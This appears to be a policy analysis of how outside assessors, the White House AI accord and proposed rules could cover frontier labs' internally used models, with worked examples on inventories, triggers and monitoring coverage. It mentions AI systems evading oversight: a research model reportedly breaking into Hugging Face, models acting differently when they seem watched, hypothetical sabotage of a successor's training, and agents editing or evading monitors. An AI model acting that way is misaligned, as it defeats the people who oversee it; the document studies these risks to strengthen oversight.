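Suppose OpenAI's models ran a million internal sessions and Apollo checked 3,000 of them at random, finding no subversion. If one session in 1,000 contained an attempt, a sample that size would include none only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), so Apollo could be fairly confident that there were fewer than 1,000 attempts. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten, it would have to check about 260,000 sessions, which six people could do only with a lot of help from AI. It would learn more from a smaller search of the riskiest sessions, such as those in which agents could change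 monitoring software.

The result also depends on whether sabotage is detectable. Even a search of every session could miss it if a model can plan sabotage without writing anything suspicious and the sabotage itself looks like an ordinary bug. Apollo will need to show that its method finds planted examples before a clean result is good evidence that no sabotage occurred.

Records of real work can capture behaviour that staged tests miss. In August, Transluce found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use do not help to anticipate new problems. Apollo's plan partly answers this by pairing the claim about internal use with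 one about difficult tests.

### A first phase or a retreat from the pledge

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

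Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which suggests to him that the company is backing away from it.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said these assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

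There are practical reasons to start small. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access to messaging channels is hard to limit because they mix safety discussions with personal information and company strategy. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which somewhat supports OpenAI's account. Few companies have shown outsiders as much of their training as OpenAI has.

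For now, though, the critics are right about the terms. Transluce has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, yet it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Employees can talk to most colleagues without permission, and they stay longer than six weeks. Whether OpenAI has broken its promise or only begun to keep it depends on the next agreements. If they include access to relevant Slack channels, free conversation with staff and the right to publish findings about internal models, that would be good evidence that this was a first phase.

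### Independence and payment

Embedded auditors may lose their independence, a risk that remote testing mostly avoids. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the developer and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock et al. suggest that the auditors' colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. Short pilots also reduce the risk, but they give assessors less time to understand the systems.

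Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another remains because the 2027 assessment is not yet settled and OpenAI could decide against it after a harsh report. Apollo Research handles personal conflicts by excluding anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

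According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI, Goodfire's host, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence, although it could become a takeover target again.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting is normal elsewhere. For example, countries must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites. A developer could misuse this power to keep out its best-informed critics, so it would help if assessors disclosed how many people the developer had rejected.

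### Confidentiality and serious findings

Developers have reason to worry about what assessors write down. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a report on an AI company's failures could likewise end up in a lawsuit. If assessments stay voluntary, only the companies that accept them take on this risk.

Under its agreement, Apollo may publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that colleagues often turn off a monitor to save time. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If they do not, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works least well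 for practices that leave no record, where embedded access should help most.

A serious finding may also need action before a report comes out. OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is standard practice for software flaws, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The delay makes less sense for a problem such as poor staffing of the team that reviews alerts, which outsiders cannot exploit so directly.

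Transluce can take disputes about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can go to the committee directly if that fails. This gives it a way around managers who might want to bury a result. But the terms it lists do not require OpenAI to stop using a model while the committee considers a finding, or provide for a report to any government. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer publish a response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts. As a later step, they would bring in a government body when a particularly serious problem remained unresolved. Until a government body has that role, an assessor who discovered that an internal model was sabotaging its successor's training would depend on OpenAI's leaders and board to stop it.

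### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord involves more companies but is far less detailed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point plan on 29 September after a meeting with President Trump. It centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a government task force to oversee the work adopted its charter in mid-October.

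The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies, this time listing Musk's company as SpaceX. Stan (2026) sets out the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Subject | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Set one up inside the company to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
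| Auditor | Appoint one from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Publish a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Standards for those controls | Bring a minimum set into force inside the company | 31 January 2027 |
| Board review | Try to have an independent committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The sequence is also awkward, because auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. They could use that time to learn how the company operates, but if they helped write the standards, they would later be judging their own work.

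A company that hires an auditor normally chooses and pays it. This is also true of financial auditors, but they work under laws and a regulator that the accord does not provide. Illinois has gone further with a statute, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

### Whether the auditors will examine internal use

The published commitments do not settle whether the auditors must look at models that only staff use. They contain no test for which models are covered and no mention of internal deployment or automated research.

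One can reasonably argue that the accord covers internal use. It calls for controls to monitor what models can do, and a model has its abilities before it is released. An auditor checking whether those controls work would have good reason to ask about every capable model in the company. The accord also followed a summer in which the best-known failure involved an unreleased model.

The opposite reading is just as easy to defend. In auditing, "internal controls" means a company's own rules and checks, whatever they apply to, so the word "internal" does not mean that models used internally are covered. "Model safety" could mean the safety of products. A company might instruct its auditor to "review the controls on models available to customers", while a competitor might ask for a review of "all models used by staff or agents". Both would have hired an external auditor by 31 December, but only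 the competitor's auditor would see a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI may end up with wider coverage because it treats its embedded assessments, which focus on training and internal use, as part of meeting the accord. That would be OpenAI's choice, and the accord would not require the other five companies to do the same. The contracts that companies sign with their auditors this month and the minimum standards due at the end of January will probably determine how much each company's assurance covers. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines require companies to publish those contracts.

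## How the perimeters compare and how to require internal coverage

The White House accord leaves six companies and their auditors to decide whether a check will cover internal models. In most of the earlier cases, developers also had a large say in what was covered.

| Case | Who draws the boundary | Trigger | Internal systems | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificates | The company | Its decision to seek a certificate | Covered only if the chosen scope includes them | An accredited certifier |
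| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | The company | Its own judgement of risk, capability or scale | Covered above a level the company sets | Mostly the company |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | A capability level and, for one duty, "large-scale" internal deployment | Partly covered, with the wording in dispute | OpenAI's advisory group and leaders |
| The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | The kind of work, for monitoring; set dates and questions, for the inquiry | The July evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring | OpenAI, then three outside investigators |
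| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Legislators | Placing on the market or putting into service | Systems covered, models in dispute | The AI Office |
| California and New York laws | Legislators, though companies write the frameworks | Release, "extensive" internal use, and a quarterly date | Covered by confidential summaries | State offices with no right to the data |
| METR's pilot | METR and four companies, by agreement | A four-week window | The most capable internal models | METR |
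| Embedded assessments and the accord | Contracts between companies and assessors | Agreed start dates and deadlines | Some at OpenAI; unclear under the accord | Assessors and auditors the companies choose |

Only the EU AI Act both lets outsiders set the boundary of what is covered and gives outsiders a legal right to examine what is inside it. Whether that boundary includes internal models is disputed.

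### How well Kwon and Casper's three gaps fit

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how regulation treats internal systems: the scope is unclear, systems that keep changing are assessed at fixed points, and regulators lack information. They studied only laws, one bill and the EU's code, so examining the certificates, company frameworks and voluntary assessments can show whether the same gaps occur elsewhere.

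Unclear scope is a problem in at least five of the eight cases. Companies and regulators can argue about "large-scale", "extensively" and "own use", and the accord does not mention internal deployment. But some of the omissions were explicit. An ISO scope statement can clearly exclude a research cluster, the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry listed six excluded subjects, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results on internal-only models. Better definitions would not prevent these exclusions, so a rule must also limit what a company may leave out.

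The second gap fits less well. ISO auditors return every year, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and California receives summaries every quarter. The main weakness is that companies usually decide for themselves whether a change between those dates matters. Small changes can then add up without prompting a new assessment, as in the earlier example of a model that improved by 2% a week.

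Kwon and Casper describe the lack of information as circular. A regulator needs to know a model's training computation, abilities and uses to show that a law applies, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the developers, though not their models.

The Hugging Face incident shows another gap, this one inside the company. Early warnings reached staff, but no clear rule required them to stop the test. A regulator with the same information would have needed the power to halt internal work, so a rule requiring internal coverage should include a duty to act on findings as well as a duty to report them.

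### A draft requirement

A law could close most of these gaps with six clauses, and a customer or insurer could put similar ones in a contract:

1. The assessment covers every AI model and system that the developer trains, tests or uses. To exclude one, the developer must record what it is, why leaving it out is safe, who approved the exclusion and when it ends.
2. The developer keeps an inventory of these systems. Every three months, an outside assessor compares the inventory with computing and access records.
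3. The developer completes a full assessment before a system can change training code, training data, safety tests, monitoring or security controls, or before its total use passes a fixed amount of computing, whichever comes first.
4. The developer assesses the system again when it differs by more than a stated amount from the last version assessed.
5. The developer publishes a general description of each exclusion with the results, and gives the details to the regulator or assessor.
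6. The developer suspends any system that lacks a valid assessment or whose assessment finds an unacceptable risk. False or missing inventory entries carry a penalty scaled to revenue.

Under the draft's first clause, a system that nobody mentions is covered, and the developer has to argue for leaving it out. This reverses the usual starting point. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that external assurance largely left out the risks of using frontier models internally before release. The developer could easily justify excluding a small model that has no tools and whose output never enters training data. "Research use" alone would not be enough, because it describes most of the systems that cause concern.

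A developer can switch off a safeguard without excluding the system. For a hacking test, it could remove a model's refusals but keep the model in the inventory and monitor its reasoning. The assessor would first have to examine the sandbox, the monitoring and the rule for stopping the test. Exclusions need an end date because the reasons for them can stop applying. For example, a toy model that a company excludes in January may have access to the training code by April.

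### Checking the inventory against other records

An inventory is complete only if the developer is willing and able to include every system. The payment card standard deals with a similar problem by requiring companies to search for card data outside the boundary they have drawn. An AI assessor can search computing and access records for systems missing from the inventory.

Suppose a company's records show that internal AI use took 15 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the systems in its inventory account for 14.1 million. The assessor would ask about the other 0.9 million, or 6%. The company has also issued 500 access credentials to agents, and 488 of them match systems in the inventory. One of the other 12 belongs to a small agent that can edit monitoring software. That agent used only 40 chip-hours, so the assessor would not have found it from the computing records alone. Access records,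 in turn, could miss a large unlisted model that an employee runs from a personal account.

The assessor also needs to know that the model in use is the one in the inventory. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each model version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor could check a running model against the filed version. The hash would not reveal a new system prompt, an extra tool or broader permissions, which the inventory would have to record separately. Even light fine-tuning changes the hash, so the inventory should also record which versions descend from the same model.

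A determined company could falsify its inventory and logs. Records of chip purchases and bills from cloud providers are harder to falsify because other companies hold copies.

### Triggers based on function, computing and headcount

Kwon and Casper describe the main trade-off in choosing a trigger. A trigger based on function depends on whether a system does consequential work, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are close to what makes a system dangerous, but regulators may have to trust the company's description. A limit on total computing is easier to verify but may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Such a limit also restricts how long a company can run a model before meeting its security obligations.

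| Trigger | Example | What it misses | How to game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent can change training data or monitoring software | Dangerous uses that the list omits | Have an employee approve every change without reading it | Check permissions and review times |
| Computing | One million model-hours in total | A small agent with broad permissions | Divide the work among variants | Count related models together |
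| Headcount | 100 employees have access | A few people directing thousands of agents | Send requests through a few operators | Count the people behind each request, and the agents |

The first trick is hard to detect from documentation. If an employee approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds on average. The company could say that a human made every decision, but the review times would suggest that the agent was effectively changing the code on its own.

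A simpler way to avoid an assessment is to divide the work among several variants of a model. If the limit were one million model-hours, a company could run five variants for 900,000 hours each, a total of 4.5 million, without being assessed. Counting the hours of all versions with the same parent together would prevent this. The rule should also count smaller models trained on the parent's output, since their weights may look unrelated to the parent's.

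The three hypothetical uses in the section on California's law show why headcount is a poor trigger. A headcount trigger would cover only the office assistant, the safest of the three. A computing trigger would soon cover the research fleet but could take years to cover the agent that changed monitoring software. A function trigger would cover both of these riskier systems from the start, so function is the best main trigger. A computing threshold can then cover heavy uses that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

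### Reassessment after cumulative change

The EU's Code lists new tools and more computing per task as possible reasons to update a report on a model, but leaves the decision to the developer. A stricter rule would set thresholds in advance and measure changes from the last assessed version. It might require a new assessment when the system gains any permission on the trigger list, loses a safeguard, or scores ten points higher on an agreed test, or when the number of agents doubles.

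The invented developer described earlier went from 500 agents in March to 4,000 in July. Its fleet would have doubled on 1 April, 1 May and 1 July, so it would have needed three new assessments in five months. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, limited audit takes six to eight weeks, so the April assessment would still be under way when the May one began.

The depth of each assessment therefore has to vary. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal that developers update their reports when a change invalidates the previous safety case, with more detail for larger increases in risk. If the number of agents doubles but their permissions stay the same, the assessor might check only whether the monitors and human reviewers can keep up. If the agents gain permission to edit monitoring software, the assessor would need to do a full assessment. Gomez and colleagues find that audit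 results about models go out of date faster than results about company governance, so a yearly review of the board's role may be enough.

### What to disclose and to whom

Charnock and colleagues divide useful information about internal models into four categories. The table shows what would go into public summaries and what into private reports.

| Category | What the developer reports | For the public | For regulators or trusted assessors |
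|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models, test scores, share of computing, large differences in ability | General summaries; the model's family after a short delay | Exact computing figures; the model's family at once |
| Usage | Tasks, time without human steering, share of training changes that an expert reviews | Broad kinds of task | The training processes involved and the degree of autonomy |
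| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, access controls, stress tests, scores on misalignment tests | Alignment methods and a redacted account of safeguards | Specific monitors and the weaknesses that tests found |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, staff rules, planned responses to bad behaviour, who has access | A summary of policies | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

The split is provisional, and Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what becomes public until the dangers of disclosure are clearer. They would have a company that can disclose only a few things start with four: which behaviours it monitors and how it responds, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, and how much human experts review changes to the training process. They want a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.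 A separate report works better than a section in a system card, because a card tied to one release can miss internal uses unrelated to that model.

They considered asking for the total number of internal deployments but gave it lower priority. It deserves higher priority when the goal is to judge coverage. If a company discloses that it runs 40 internal systems and that its report covers 12, readers know to ask about the other 28. Without the total, they could mistake a detailed account of the 12 for a complete one. Amodei made a similar point in September about Anthropic's long model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

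### Why 95% coverage can mislead

Suppose a developer whose agents run one million sessions a month announces that it monitors 95% of their activity. The monitor reads all 950,000 sessions with normal safeguards and none of the 50,000 with reduced safeguards.

Assume agents attempt something seriously harmful in one of every 50,000 normal sessions. The table shows what share of all such attempts the monitor could detect if they were equally common, ten times as common or 100 times as common in the other sessions.

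| Rate with reduced safeguards | Attempts in monitored sessions | Attempts in unmonitored sessions | Share of attempts the monitor could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 times higher | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 100 times higher | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The announced figure matches the share of harmful attempts within the monitor's coverage only if safeguards make no difference. The last row uses a ratio like the best-case figure OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face incident. Monitors also miss some of the attempts they cover. If this one catches 80% of the attempts it covers, it would catch about 15 of the 119 in the last row, or 13%.

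The choice of unit can also mislead, because a company could truthfully publish monitoring coverage as a share of sessions or as a share of running time. If a normal session lasts ten minutes and a session with reduced safeguards lasts 100, the monitored sessions make up only 66% of the agents' total running time.

A better report would describe each group of sessions separately, giving the number and length of sessions, the agents' broadest permissions, the safeguards that were off, and the share the monitor read. It would also state how many planted examples of misconduct the monitor caught and how quickly staff responded. One entry might read: "Hacking evaluations: 50,000 sessions, refusals off, no monitoring, exclusion ends 31 March." If the company wants a headline figure, it should use the coverage of its riskiest group, which here is zero.

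### Consequences

The advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53. The fines are also small. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the fine. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue leaves a model out of its inventory and has a 5% chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000, while a fine of 2% of revenue, or $400 million, has an expected cost of $20 million. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would increase the expected cost of the smaller fine to only $500,000 and that of the larger fine to $200 million.

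Kwon and Casper list two other options. A regulator could block a company's external releases until its internal systems comply, or hold executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent those systems. Blocking releases would hurt most companies that sell products, but would do little to stop one that preferred to keep its best model for itself. Suspending internal use deals with the danger more directly.

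Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports letting the government block internal training and deployment that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that liability alone gives companies the right incentives.

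Penalties should be heaviest for false and missing entries. If companies were penalized as heavily for admitting an exclusion as for hiding one, they would have a reason to hide it. A regulator could let companies correct honest omissions without a fine if they reported them within, say, 30 days.

### Amodei's waiting period

The same November essay proposes that after a developer produces a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it should have to wait before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding.

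Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

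Two analyses estimate how much the wait would slow AI progress. They are *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
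|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI R&D (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide and makes the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The delays are modest because researchers can continue with the last model that completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei wrote about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the November proposals would not provide that much time.

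The wait may be more valuable for assurance than for slowing progress, because it sets a date before an important internal use, which release-based rules do not. Sixty days would also be long enough for the rapid six-to-eight-week audit that Gomez and colleagues describe, but 14 days would not.

But the proposal has gaps as a rule for internal coverage. It restricts only work that makes future models more capable. On the first day, a company could still let the new model edit monitoring software, manage security or do safety research, all of which would give a misaligned model good opportunities for sabotage. The proposal also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because that happened during testing, which the wait is partly meant to allow.

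A company could also keep its models from counting as having "significantly greater capabilities" by improving them in small steps, none of which seems significant. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The wait starts when the developer files the hash of the exact version it intends to use, so tests of an early version would not count towards the wait for a later one. Until the wait ends, staff could use the model only for safety testing, though the auditor could release one named version to deal with a specific emergency.

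That stricter version closes more gaps, but it could make some worrying behaviour harder to detect. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored work. A 60-day wait spent entirely on staged tests might miss similar behaviour. The wait should probably include a small trial on real tasks, with narrow permissions and full monitoring. Amodei's wording permits such a trial as long as the work does not improve future models. annawang's rule should state that the trial counts as safety testing.

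### Objections about burden, secrecy and security

Kwon and Casper warn that a badly designed rule could discourage useful experiments. The draft limits the burden by requiring an inventory entry for every version but a full assessment for only a few.

Suppose a company produces 600 model versions in a month. Of these, 570 never receive tools, so software can record them automatically. Another 27 have ordinary permissions and need only standard monitoring. The last three meet a trigger for full assessment. If each assessment takes 200 hours of staff time, the three take 600 hours, about a month's work for four people. Assessing all 600 would take 120,000 hours, a month's work for about 800 people. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the inventory and reporting process, but they did not measure it. A developer could reasonably ask for a trial period before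 the penalties take effect.

Secrecy can justify redacting a report, but not leaving a model out of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal research might lead a company's competitors to speed up their own research. Publishing rough proportions, or giving the figures only to a regulator, would reduce that risk. Confidentiality can't protect a company from a regulator that finds its practices inadequate, but identifying inadequate practices is one purpose of the assessment.

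The security objection is harder to answer because a thief could learn from a complete inventory which models are most valuable and which are least protected. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that developers describe their security programmes publicly in general terms and give details to a designated agency on request. The full inventory could stay on the developer's systems, where assessors would read it without taking copies. The developer should also keep the inventory away from its AI agents, since a misaligned agent could use details of the monitors to avoid them.

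Gomez and colleagues discuss a stricter arrangement in which only the company's own head of audit sees the most sensitive material and outsiders rely on confirmed answers. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but assessors would again depend on the company's account of itself. That may be a fair compromise for a detailed diagram of a sandbox, but it would be a poor one for the list of models, which outsiders need in order to discover what the company left out.
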